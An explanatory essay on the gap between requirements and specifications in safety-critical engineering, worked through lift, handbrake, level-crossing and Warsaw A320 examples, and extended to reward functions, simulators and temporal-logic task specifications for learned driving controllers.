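# Testing learned controllers against requirements rather than specifications in safety-critical systems

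## How do requirements differ from specifications?

In software and systems engineering, a requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the world, such as that no car hits a pedestrian or that no train enters a crossing while the gate is up. A specification is a condition on what a machine does at its own inputs and outputs, for example that the computer sends the command for full braking when the distance sensor reads 20 metres or less. People ordinarily use the two words interchangeably, and so do some official documents. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, points out that the 1998 IEEE standard on the subject does not distinguish between them. Researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, do distinguish between them, because a machine can fully meet its specification and still fail to prevent the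 harm it was installed to prevent.

In a safety-critical system, such as an aircraft or a railway signal, that harm is death or injury. *tl;dr* (Kang and Shaw, 2024) cites a National Academies study that traced only 3% of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to usability problems and a poor understanding of the requirements. Accidents seldom have a single cause, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But even if it were several times higher, testing software against its specification would miss the causes of most such accidents. The same gap between requirements and specification exists when the controller is a neural network, but it is harder to see because the network learned its behaviour in training and no engineer wrote it down.

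### The world and the machine

Most of the vocabulary comes from the British software engineer Michael Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave. According to Zave, it began in a joint paper of the early 1990s and continued in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" in 1997, and the two then condensed it into a "reference model" published with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes the machine from its environment. The machine is the computer together with the programs that developers write for it. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people observe and judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the floors, shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers.

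The machine and its environment can affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. For example, switching on the lift motor is an event in both the machine and the motor, and the machine controls it. The second-floor sensor being on is a state of both a switch in the shaft and a bit in the machine's memory, and the environment controls it. A passenger giving up waiting and walking off is an event private to the environment, so the machine has no access to it.

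Requirements mostly concern private phenomena, because what customers care about is usually something the machine cannot directly sense or control. Easterbrook's example is a building that only authorised people may enter. A lock can sense a typed password but not whether the person typing it is authorised, so the specification has to be about passwords. The link between passwords and authority has to come from facts about people, namely that authorised staff receive passwords, remember them and keep them to themselves. Easterbrook notes that the same lock might work well in an office but fail in a care home whose residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them.

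Jackson's lift example shows such a link in numbers. The machine must bring the car to a floor and stop it there, but the car's position is not a shared phenomenon. The program therefore relies on given facts about the lift. With the motor on and its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. After the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches. So the machine starts the motor, waits for the sensor to come on and switches the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor and coasts 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch short. The coasting distance is a property of the winding gear and does not appear in the program. If a worn brake increased it to 12 inches, the same correct program would stop the car nearly four inches above the floor.

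### Wishes, facts and the argument that joins them

Jackson uses two terms from grammar to separate the parts of this reasoning. Requirements and specifications are optative, meaning that they express what the machine's owners want it to make true. Statements about coasting lifts and forgetful residents are indicative, meaning that they express facts that hold whatever the machine does. Engineers call these indicative statements domain knowledge or, more cautiously, domain assumptions. In the wording of Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* repeats for students, an indicative statement describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine".

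Jackson insists that the domain assumptions have to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running in it, so the difference is not between present and future. A new machine often changes its surroundings, and some changes, such as those in traffic patterns and human habits, are hard to predict. An assumption about how pedestrians behave near cars may be accurate today but wrong in a city full of cars that always yield.

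With R for the requirement, S for the specification and D for the domain assumptions (Jackson writes E, for environment), the three should stand in this relation:

D, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R can be deduced from D and S with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson insists on deduction because merely asserting that R is true whenever D and S are true would be another claim about the environment, which could itself be mistaken. Every premise the deduction needs must therefore be written down. Requirements engineers call this deduction a satisfaction argument.

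Jackson requires that S refer only to shared phenomena and that a programmer be able to show that a program meets it without relying on any fact about the environment. In practice, he argues, a specification should reduce to statements of two forms: whenever c is true, cause e within time t; and whenever c is true, do not permit e. Here c is a condition that the machine can evaluate from the history of the shared phenomena, and e is an event under the machine's control. "Stop the car level with the floor" is not an acceptable specification, because a programmer would have to know how far the car coasts. An acceptable one is "When the floor sensor comes on, switch off the motor within 10 milliseconds". People who know lifts are then responsible for D and for the deduction, and people who know computers are responsible for S.

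That division is also dangerous, because the programmers can do their job properly without learning that D is false.

In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde sorts domain assumptions by how they might fail. A domain property holds by natural law or physical constraint. A domain hypothesis is expected to hold but could turn out to be false, for instance that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees. An expectation is a demand on some part of the world that the machine cannot enforce, for instance that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. Engineers can negotiate or weaken a requirement but not a domain property, and an expectation may need training, signs or written procedures to make people meet it. Van Lamsweerde treats definitions separately because a definition, such as how large an increase counts as a "rising" engine speed, can be badly chosen but is neither true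 nor false.

An older tradition reaches nearly the same structure from control engineering. In the four-variable model, which Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, set out in full, the variables are the monitored quantities m that the system should measure, the controlled quantities c that it should influence, the values i in the computer's input registers and the values o in its output registers. Each is a function of time. Five relations connect them. NAT holds what nature and existing equipment allow between m and c, and REQ holds what the system's owners permit. IN describes the sensors, OUT the actuators, and SOF the software. The software is acceptable if, for all values of the variables,

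IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

REQ corresponds to R. SOF takes the place of S, although SOF describes what the software does and S states what it should do. IN, OUT and NAT together make up D, and this split is useful in practice because it separates assumptions that might fail in the sensor, in the actuator or in the physics outside. If IN, OUT or NAT is false on some occasion, the left side of the formula is false, so the formula accepts any behaviour of the software. Parnas and Madey acknowledge this and, for broken devices, propose extra "fail-soft" versions of the condition, with weaker assumptions and a weaker REQ. A wet road is harder to handle this way, because every device on the car is working.

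### The handbrake and the air conditioner

Van Lamsweerde's running example is a controller that takes off a car's handbrake automatically, so that the driver does not have to. He writes the lowest level of the argument like this:

- R: if the engine speed is rising, the handbrake is off.
- S: if the variable motor.Regime has the value "up", the variable handBrakeCtrl has the value "off".
- Sensor assumption: motor.Regime has the value "up" if and only if the engine speed is rising.
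- Actuator assumption: handBrakeCtrl has the value "off" if and only if the handbrake is off.

If the engine speed is rising, motor.Regime reads "up" under the sensor assumption. A machine that satisfies S then sets handBrakeCtrl to "off", and the handbrake comes off under the actuator assumption, as R requires. The argument is valid, and a tester can check S at a desk by setting one variable and reading the other.

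The purpose of R is to have the handbrake off exactly when the driver wants to start. Van Lamsweerde connects R to this purpose by adding that the engine speed rises if and only if someone presses the accelerator, and that someone presses it if and only if the driver wants to start. Satisfaction arguments often form chains like this one, in which the conclusion at one level is a premise at the next.

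On a hot day, the air conditioner starts and the engine speed rises without anyone pressing the accelerator. The sensor reports the rise correctly, the machine meets S, and the actuator does as commanded, so the handbrake releases even though the driver meant to stay put, perhaps on a hill. Both linking assumptions in the list above remain true, but the statement higher up, that the engine speed rises only when someone presses the accelerator, is false. Van Lamsweerde finds this problem by obstacle analysis, a systematic search for conditions that would make a statement fail, and rates it as both critical and very likely in summer.

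The air conditioner in the example has no obvious connection with handbrakes, so an engineer who drew the natural boundary around the relevant parts of the world would have left it out. R, as listed, was satisfied, because the engine speed rose and the handbrake came off, so a test against R would have passed, as would the test against S. "Requirement" is a relative term here. R counts as a requirement because it is a condition on the world, but it stands in for a condition on what drivers want, and that substitution rests on its own assumptions.

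### The landing at Warsaw

Researchers often illustrate the difference with an accident involving reverse thrust, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing and is extremely dangerous in flight. Easterbrook, following Jackson, states the requirement that reverse thrust should be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and at no other time. Software cannot directly sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, but it can sense pulses from the wheels, so the specification makes reverse thrust available if and only if there are wheel pulses. The argument that this meets the requirement relies on two assumptions: there are pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The second assumption is false on a wet runway, where a tyre can aquaplane, or ride on a film of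 water without turning. When the pilot then calls for reverse thrust, the software keeps it unavailable, as specified, even though the aircraft is moving on the runway at high speed.

The story is based on Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, killing two of the 70 people on board. Van Lamsweerde says only that the accident "might have resulted" from the assumption about turning wheels, and the caution is justified because the real logic was different. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the thrust reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its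 wheels, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots at both main gears. The wheel brakes depended on neither condition and had their own wheel-speed threshold.

Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, and they approached about 20 knots faster than normal, with a tailwind. The right gear touched down 770 metres beyond the start of a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the crew had already pulled the reverser levers to full. According to the commission, the extra speed kept the wings lifting, so too little of the aircraft's weight rested on the left strut to close its switch. Once the switch closed, the spoilers took two seconds to extend fully and the reversers five seconds to reach full power. By that time the aircraft had used about 1,900 metres of runway. It left the far end at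 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres further on.

The false assumption was closer to "both struts are under load if and only if the aircraft is on the runway" than to anything about turning wheels. Aquaplaning did play a part. The commission thought that it probably began with the rollout, and it lengthened the stop. Wheels that were slow to spin up would also explain why the spoilers' wheel-speed alternative did not help. The logic was only part of the cause, since the commission also faulted the crew for disregarding a cockpit display that showed a tailwind above the permitted limit, and for trying to brake when they should have gone around for another attempt. The textbook version still gets the structure right. The designers needed something the computer could sense to represent "on the runway", and they chose a proxy that nearly always agrees with it but failed to do so for nine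 seconds during this landing.

The requirement also has two parts that conflict, since the reversers must stay shut in the air and open on the ground. Requiring compression on both sides of the landing gear makes the reversers very unlikely to open in the air, but more likely to stay shut on the ground after a fast, slightly banked landing in a crosswind, which is how pilots tend to land after a windshear warning.

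### Two ways to derive a specification wrongly

A specification is wrongly derived if a machine can meet it while the requirement remains unmet. Since the specification is supposed to follow from a deduction, either the deduction is invalid or it is valid but starts from a false assumption. Jackson draws the same distinction when he attributes failures to faulty reasoning about the environment or to "faulty approximations" to its reality.

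A system can meet its specification and still violate its requirement, either because the argument from one to the other is invalid or because one of its premises is false. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of course slides, uses the example of a level crossing. The requirement, R, is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification, S, is that the machine starts to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. Suppose the designers assume only that the gate takes 10 seconds to come down. Even if that is true, R does not follow from S, because nothing limits the speed of the trains. If they also assume that trains travel at less than 20 metres per second, a train needs more than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres, and R follows. If the railway later runs trains at 30 metres per second, the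 argument is still valid but the speed assumption is false, and a train reaches the crossing in 6.7 seconds, while the gate is still moving.

The two faults can be hard to tell apart. Any invalid argument becomes valid if someone adds the missing premise, and that premise is often something the designers took for granted. Whether the fault at Warsaw was bad reasoning or a false assumption therefore depends partly on what the designers had written down, and van Lamsweerde speaks of the *implicit* use of a wrong domain property. The distinction is still useful because people find the two faults in different ways. If D, S and R are precise enough, an engineer can find an invalid argument by checking the logic, and Easterbrook thinks a computer could in principle do this check. But someone has to check the actual trains to discover that they now run at 30 metres per second.

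Van Lamsweerde requires the specification, the assumptions and the domain properties to be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail everything. A team whose assumptions contain a hidden contradiction can therefore "prove" any requirement.

A test that checks only S cannot expose either fault. Such a test feeds inputs to the machine, records its outputs, and checks whether the pairs satisfy S. Both faults lie in the relation between S and R, so the test would return the same verdict whether or not that relation was sound. For the aircraft in Easterbrook's version, a tester would confirm that reverse thrust is available when there are wheel pulses and unavailable when there are none, in every mode of the software. The tester could complete all of these cases without checking whether wheel pulses correspond to being on the runway. More tests of this kind would not help,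 nor would a mathematical proof that the program meets S. Kang and Shaw make the same point about a self-driving car, whose safety depends on accurate sensors, working steering, weather that allows clear camera images and, in some designs, a driver ready to take over. If one of these fails, even thorough verification of the control software against its specification cannot ensure safety.

### Braking for a pedestrian

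Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour). The requirement is that it does not collide with a pedestrian. The specification is that it brakes fully once a pedestrian is within 20 metres. Strictly, by Jackson's rule, the specification must refer to the *reported* distance, and accurate reporting is one of the domain assumptions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the pedestrian is standing still in the lane and the brakes act immediately.

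A car that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s begins full braking 20 metres from a pedestrian, as specified. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², it stops in 225/14, or about 16 metres, and meets the requirement not to hit the pedestrian with nearly 4 metres to spare. On a wet road, the deceleration might be only 4 m/s², which increases the stopping distance to 225/8, or about 28 metres. The speed that remains after a distance d is √(v² − 2ad), so the car hits the pedestrian at √(225 − 160), or about 8 m/s (29 km/h), even though it met the specification.

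| Road | Speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Speed at the pedestrian (m/s) | S met? | R met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 15 | 7 | 16.1 | stops before | yes | yes |
| Wet | 15 | 4 | 28.1 | 8.1 | yes | no |
| Dry | 18 | 7 | 23.1 | 6.6 | yes | no |

On the wet road, the designers' reasoning is valid, but their assumption that full braking gives 7 m/s² is false. The bottom row shows the other fault, a missing assumption. Suppose the designers wrote down the deceleration but forgot to state any limit on speed. At 18 metres per second on a dry road, everything they wrote down is true, but the car still hits the pedestrian.

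We can find the assumptions the argument needs by working backwards. To stop within 20 metres from 15 metres per second, the car must decelerate at an average of at least 225/40, or about 5.6 m/s². On the dry road it has 4 metres to spare, which it covers in about a quarter of a second at 15 metres per second. If the sensor, computer and hydraulics together take longer than that to respond, the car hits the pedestrian on the dry road too. None of these numbers appears in the specification. In all three rows, a log of the controller's inputs and outputs at the decisive moment would show a reported distance of 20 metres followed by a command for full braking.

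Failing a check of S does not show that R is at risk, either. A controller that began braking at 30 metres would have stopped in time in every row, but it would have failed a test against a specification that called for full braking *if and only if* the pedestrian was within 20 metres.

### Controllers that learn

So far the machine has been a program that someone wrote, but a learned controller gets its behaviour from training. Its core is a policy, which maps observations, such as camera images, speed and measured distances, to actions, such as commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the network and the training procedure, which sets the numbers.

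In supervised training, the procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs resemble recorded examples, such as the actions of human drivers. Reinforcement learning does not need examples. The policy acts, a reward function scores what happens, and the procedure changes the network so that actions that led to high total scores become more likely. A reward function for a self-driving car might give a small positive score for each metre of progress, a small penalty for harsh braking and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. The reward function has roughly the role that a specification has in written software, although it is a score to maximise and not a condition to meet. The finished network need not contain any rule like "brake at 20 metres", so a person who wants to know when the car will brake has to run the network to find out.

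D and R were always somewhat informal, because they describe a physical world with endless exceptions. S was exact, because it dealt only with signals at the computer's interface with that world. Godfrey and colleagues remark in their slides that with learned machines S becomes informal too. D also has to include more. Kang and Shaw note that a system built from data depends on new kinds of assumptions about the world, such as the assumption that it will not drift away from the training data.

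Reinforcement learning takes many trials, and most of the early ones go badly, so engineers generally run them in a simulator, a program that computes how the world would respond to each action. The policy and simulator form a closed loop. The policy commands braking, the simulator computes the car's new speed and position, the policy receives these as its next observation, and the cycle repeats until the car has stopped or hit something. In an open-loop check, the tester presents an observation and reads off the action without computing what would have followed. Open-loop checks suit conditions of the form that Jackson allows in specifications. A collision happens in the world some seconds after the command, so a tester has to close the loop to see one, whether real or simulated.

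The simulator's programmers then define the world inside the loop, and their equations are domain assumptions written as code. If they fixed tyre grip at its dry-road value, the car that brakes at 20 metres stops after 16 metres in every run.

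## What takes the place of the specification in a learned controller?

Engineers make choices that determine when a neural network brakes, but they don't write a rule such as "brake fully once a pedestrian is within 20 metres". *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which uses automated driving as its example, lists the lack of requirements and design specifications among the characteristics of machine-learning models. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the same gap in aviation, where standards expect engineers to write down the intended behaviour in "shall" statements, but with machine learning that behaviour emerges from training.

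Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several substitutes. For the car that brakes for a pedestrian, they might look like this:

| Candidate | Example | Closest to | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | +1 per metre driven, −1,000 per collision | R, as a price | any limit on acceptable risk |
| Logical task specification | "never collide, and eventually arrive" | R, as a condition | a way to train for it |
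| Training data | recordings of human drivers braking | S, as a sample | situations nobody recorded |
| Measures with thresholds | "detects at least 99% of pedestrians" | S, as an average | which pedestrians make up the other 1% |
| Property written after training | "if the reported distance is 20 metres or less, the output is full braking" | S, exactly | all other inputs |

None of the examples contains D, which the simulator supplies in reinforcement learning.

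### Reward functions

Unlike a specification in Jackson's sense, a reward function may refer to things that the machine can neither sense nor control. The code that computes the reward runs alongside the simulator during training, so it can check whether the car has hit someone even if the car's own sensors would not register the impact. A collision penalty is therefore a statement about the world, more like R than S, but it only lowers the reward when a collision occurs, whereas R forbids collisions.

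Suppose a car earns +1 for each metre it drives and −1,000 for each collision, and training maximises the undiscounted total. A parked car scores 0, and a car that averages λ collisions per metre scores 1 − 1,000λ per metre, so driving scores higher than parking whenever the car averages less than one collision per 1,000 metres. Ending the run at the first collision does not change this threshold, because the expected number of collisions is still λ times the expected distance. A designer who wanted driving to score higher than parking only below one collision per 100,000 kilometres would have to set the penalty at 100 million.

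Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this kind of arithmetic on published work. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at a top robotics or machine-learning venue. They chose 10 for close study and asked the authors for details missing from the papers. They then tested the reward functions in these 10 papers with eight "sanity checks", which do not depend on which algorithm later maximises the reward.

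One check compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The scores could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. The reward that gives +1 per metre and −1,000 for a crash fails this check on any trip longer than 2 kilometres. On a 3-kilometre trip, for example, the car that crashes halfway scores 1,500 − 1,000 = 500, and the parked car scores 0.

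A reward can also rank the outcomes correctly and still tolerate too much risk. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of slides, gives the example of a reward that totals 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The order is right, but a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 9 − 5 = 4, which beats parking. To find such faults, Knox and colleagues solved for the probability of success p at which driving and parking score the same:

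G(parked) = p · G(arrived) + (1 − p) · G(crashed)

Here G is the total reward of a drive. They then converted p into a distance per collision by multiplying the length of the trip by p/(1 − p) + ½. At that value of p, there are on average p/(1 − p) completed trips for each trip that crashes halfway. For the +1/−1,000 reward on any trip of up to 2 kilometres, the formula gives 1,000 metres, as it should.

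Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the team estimates a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. The human figures are rough and count only collisions reported to the police, whereas the rewards also penalise minor bumps. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the papers, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards came from work on a racing video game, for which real-world safety is the wrong standard.

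The designers may have had a practical reason for such leniency. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so under a heavy penalty the quickest way to a better score is to stop moving. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that baselines penalised for collisions but not rewarded for progress settled near zero speed. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at the level that would be right on real roads, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to that level as the driving improves. The final objective would then no longer be lenient.

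Knox and colleagues also looked for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the designer expects to help, in addition to the outcomes that people want. They found it in 13 of the 19 papers. The designers had rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, for overtaking, for not changing lanes and for steering straight at all times. Each of these rewards depends on a satisfaction argument that nobody wrote out. For example, a penalty for changing lanes promotes safety only if changing lanes is more dangerous than staying put, which is false when the car in the next lane starts to weave. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". In the terms of requirements engineering, a reward should express R, but a shaped reward also includes parts of S and the assumptions those parts depend on.

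Some forms of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward.

Eight research groups told the team how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a policy, watched it drive, adjusted the weights and trained again until they were satisfied. In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners in reinforcement learning generally, reported in Knox's slides, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Weights chosen like this are settings that made one algorithm behave acceptably in one simulator, rather than a statement of what anybody wants, and they may not carry over. In experiments on a small test problem, Knox found that the reward that worked best under one set of training conditions could be inferior under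 another.

The audit is now more than five years old, but rewards of the same kind are still in use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the typical reward as a weighted sum of terms and warns that too many terms can obscure the main objective. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many terms, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car can receive indefinitely. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up progress along the lane, speed, a penalty for leaving the lane centre, and a final bonus or penalty. Progress per time step is speed multiplied by the length of the step, so the first two terms reward nearly the same thing. Knox and colleagues list such redundancy as a warning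 sign because it makes the effective penalty for a crash harder to work out.

Other recent work tries to change how people write rewards. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues that adding the objectives into one number discards their order of priority, and proposes to keep them ranked. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) keeps the single number but argues that earlier safety terms were too simple for real traffic. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents generate the reward terms, and a separate "fitness function" scores the resulting drives. If anything in this method expresses R, it has to be the fitness function, so the difficulty moves there.

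*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of drives matches a person's. In a study with 11 participants, those who were given the coefficient reported less mental effort and were more likely to pick rewards that improved the policy. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people used it to tune rewards themselves and still went through 40 iterations. The coefficient can only reflect the drives that somebody thinks to compare. If all of those drives are on dry roads, a reward's ranking can match a person's perfectly and the policy trained on that reward can still hit pedestrians in the rain.

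### The simulator as a set of domain assumptions

Training maximises the expected total reward over the drives that occur when the policy is in control. The reward function scores each drive, while the simulator determines which drives occur, because it supplies the starting situations and computes the consequences of the car's actions. Changing the simulator therefore changes the objective, even if the reward function stays the same.

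*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) formalises this. The learning algorithm can call two functions: reset(), which returns the world to its initial state, and step(a), which carries out action a and draws the next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), where s is the present state. The algorithm has no direct access to P. In a driving simulator, P is the combined effect of everything simulated, including the tyre model, the scripted pedestrians and the sensor noise, and it serves as D. Someone who knows about tyres can object to an item in a written list of domain assumptions, but a simulator comes with no such list, and its programmers may have chosen some of its assumptions only because they were easy to compute.

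With written software, engineers propose a specification S, then argue that S and the domain assumptions D together ensure the requirements R. Training starts from the simulator's version of D and a version of R expressed as rewards and penalties, and searches for a policy that scores well in the simulator. If the search succeeds, the policy suits the simulated world, but training neither uses nor produces S, so there is no intermediate statement to check.

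The search can also make the controller depend more heavily on D than a cautious engineer would. Suppose that tyre grip in the simulator always allows a deceleration of 7 m/s² and that the car approaches a standing pedestrian at 15 metres per second. Each run has a time limit, so braking earlier than necessary reduces the distance covered and therefore the reward. The best policy then brakes at just over 16 metres, the distance the car needs to stop. It omits the margin of nearly 4 metres that the hand-written rule left, because in a simulator where it never rains that margin reduces the reward and prevents no collisions. On the wet road of the earlier example, the car then hits the pedestrian at almost 10 metres per second instead of about 8.

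Actuators cause a similar problem. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, point out that a policy may drive by switching its commands rapidly between extremes. Such a policy might do well in a simulator whose steering responds instantly, but it does not transfer to real hardware, because actuators have limits. Berducci and colleagues therefore required smooth commands. This corrects for a false assumption in D by adding a condition on the machine's outputs, which is sensible if someone has noticed the assumption.

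Researchers often leave out the information a reader would need to notice a flaw in a reward. Of the ten papers Knox studied closely, only one fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of its time steps and the conditions that ended a run. The ending conditions can change which behaviour earns the most reward. One reward that Knox quotes, for crossing intersections, subtracts 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision. If a collision ends the run, crashing at once loses less reward than waiting for more than 1,000 steps, so whether the reward is safe on this point depends on how long a car can wait in the simulator.

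### Logical task specifications

Alur and colleagues consider having the engineer state the task as a logical formula instead of a reward. A common choice is linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a formula can require a robot to always avoid obstacles and eventually reach its target. (Signal temporal logic is a related logic for measured quantities such as distance.) Each run either satisfies the formula or does not, and a policy's value is the probability that a run under it satisfies the formula.

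The formula is close to R as requirements engineers understand it, because it states a condition without setting a penalty for breaking it. Testers can check the finished policy against the same formula used to train it. The formula still depends on D, because the simulator determines when statements such as "the car has collided" count as true.

Standard learning algorithms need rewards, however, so researchers translate the formula into rewards. They usually build an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how much of the task the run has completed, and attach rewards to its steps. Alur and colleagues studied when the best policy for the translated reward is also the best policy for the original formula. For the most common way of adding up rewards, some tasks have no translation that guarantees this.

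Discounting can lead training to favour a controller that fails its task more often. Most algorithms multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose a car's task is to arrive eventually, the reward is 1 on arrival, and γ is 0.99. A slow route takes 100 steps and always succeeds. A fast route takes 10 steps, but half the time the car never arrives. The expected discounted reward is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for the slow route and ½ × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45, for the fast route, so training would favour the fast route.

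Raising γ to 0.999 makes the slow route better again, with a value of 0.90 against 0.50. But if the slow route took 1,000 steps instead of 100, its value would fall back to 0.37. Alur and colleagues prove that no general fix exists. For some sets of states and actions, whatever rewards and γ the designer fixes in advance, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest reward is not the one most likely to arrive. This is true even if the rewards can depend on the entire history of the run, and the proof adapts easily to tasks of the form "never enter an unsafe state".

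To choose the discount factor γ well, a designer has to know roughly how long things take in the world. Engineers turn to reinforcement learning largely because they lack this kind of domain knowledge. γ does not appear in the requirements R, but a mistake in γ can produce a policy that maximises its reward and violates R.

Averaging the reward over an endless run, instead of discounting it, solves the problem for tasks of reaching or avoiding a state. It does not work in general for tasks such as visiting a place infinitely often, at least with rewards that depend only on which statements are true at each step. Alur and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee, for every safety formula, a limit fixed in advance on how often it will produce a policy far from the best. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of collision per step will almost never show up in training,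 yet over an endless run a collision is certain. Real controllers run for limited periods, so these results matter less in practice than they may seem to, and Alur and colleagues note that many of the translation methods work well in experiments.

Berducci and colleagues proposed one such method and tested it on small race cars. They wrote seven requirements for driving around a track and sorted them into three ranks. The car must never hit a wall (safety), it should complete a lap in a limited time (target), and five conditions on speed, position and steering are desirable (comfort). Their procedure automatically generates a reward from these requirements. The basic reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, and hitting a wall ends the run. They add a shaping term to guide the learning and show that it does not change which policy is best.

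Translating the requirements into a reward does not fully preserve their ranking. A policy that completes the lap one time in ten and hits the wall the other nine times has an expected basic reward of 0.1, while a parked car gets 0. The reward therefore favors the reckless policy, although safety ranks first among the requirements. Berducci and colleagues also defined a score for comparing policies, which gives 1 point for safety, ½ for reaching the target and up to ¼ for comfort. On this score the parked car gets at least 1 and the reckless policy at most 0.4. If some policy completes every lap without touching a wall, it is best by both measures and the disagreement does no harm. The disagreement could matter a good deal on a public road, where some risk of collision remains whatever the car does.

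### Goals that can be met in the wrong way

Research on automated planning has a formal definition that resembles that of a wrongly derived specification. In the setting of Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, a robot has a model Dᴿ of what its actions do and starts from a state Iᴿ. A user gives it a goal Gᴴ, which is a set of facts that should hold at the end. What the user actually wants is a possibly larger set, G*. The goal is misaligned if there is a sequence of actions π such that

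T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*,

where T gives the facts that hold after the robot has carried out π. Their example is a household robot that someone asks for a cup of tea. It uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. There is now a cup of tea, as the goal demanded, but not the good tea that the user had in mind. The user had pictured the robot fetching a ladder to reach the better leaves and did not know that this robot cannot climb.

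In the notation of requirements engineering, the definition means that G* does not follow from Dᴿ and Gᴴ, just as R does not follow from D and S when the satisfaction argument is invalid. Under both definitions, a statement is faulty if there is at least one bad way to meet it, even if the machine would never choose that way.

But Gᴴ is a condition on the world, not on the robot's inputs and outputs, so the fault is an incomplete requirement, which would exist before anyone derived a specification. The definition also judges every plan by the robot's own model. If the model is wrong, a plan can achieve G* according to the model and fail in the kitchen. The definition does not count this as misalignment, so it covers a missing premise but not a false one. For a policy trained in a simulator, the simulator would be the natural choice for Dᴿ. The goal "no collisions" would then be perfectly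 aligned with a wish for no collisions, even though the car would still hit the pedestrian on the wet road.

Mechergui and Sreedharan trace misalignment to what users believe about the robot, and they doubt that asking users to state their goals more fully would help. Someone ordering tea would never think to add that it should contain water. Engineers who leave a premise out of a satisfaction argument are in the same position, since people seldom write down what they cannot imagine being otherwise. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) extends the idea to rewards and calls a reward misspecified if the policy that the agent finds for it does not satisfy the user's expectations. Its framework allows for cases in which no reward would satisfy those expectations both in the user's picture of the agent and in reality. Because the definition concerns the policy that training produces, applying it requires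 examining that policy's behaviour, and reasoning about the reward alone is not enough.

### Training data and performance measures

Engineers train many learned components on examples, such as labelled images or recordings of human driving, rather than with a reward. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the software engineer Christian Kästner's view that preparing the training data corresponds to requirements engineering, not implementation, and that checking with the customer that the data lead to the right behaviour is validation. On this view, deciding how many examples of wheelchair users at night to include is a decision about what the system is for, even if it looks like a routine technical task.

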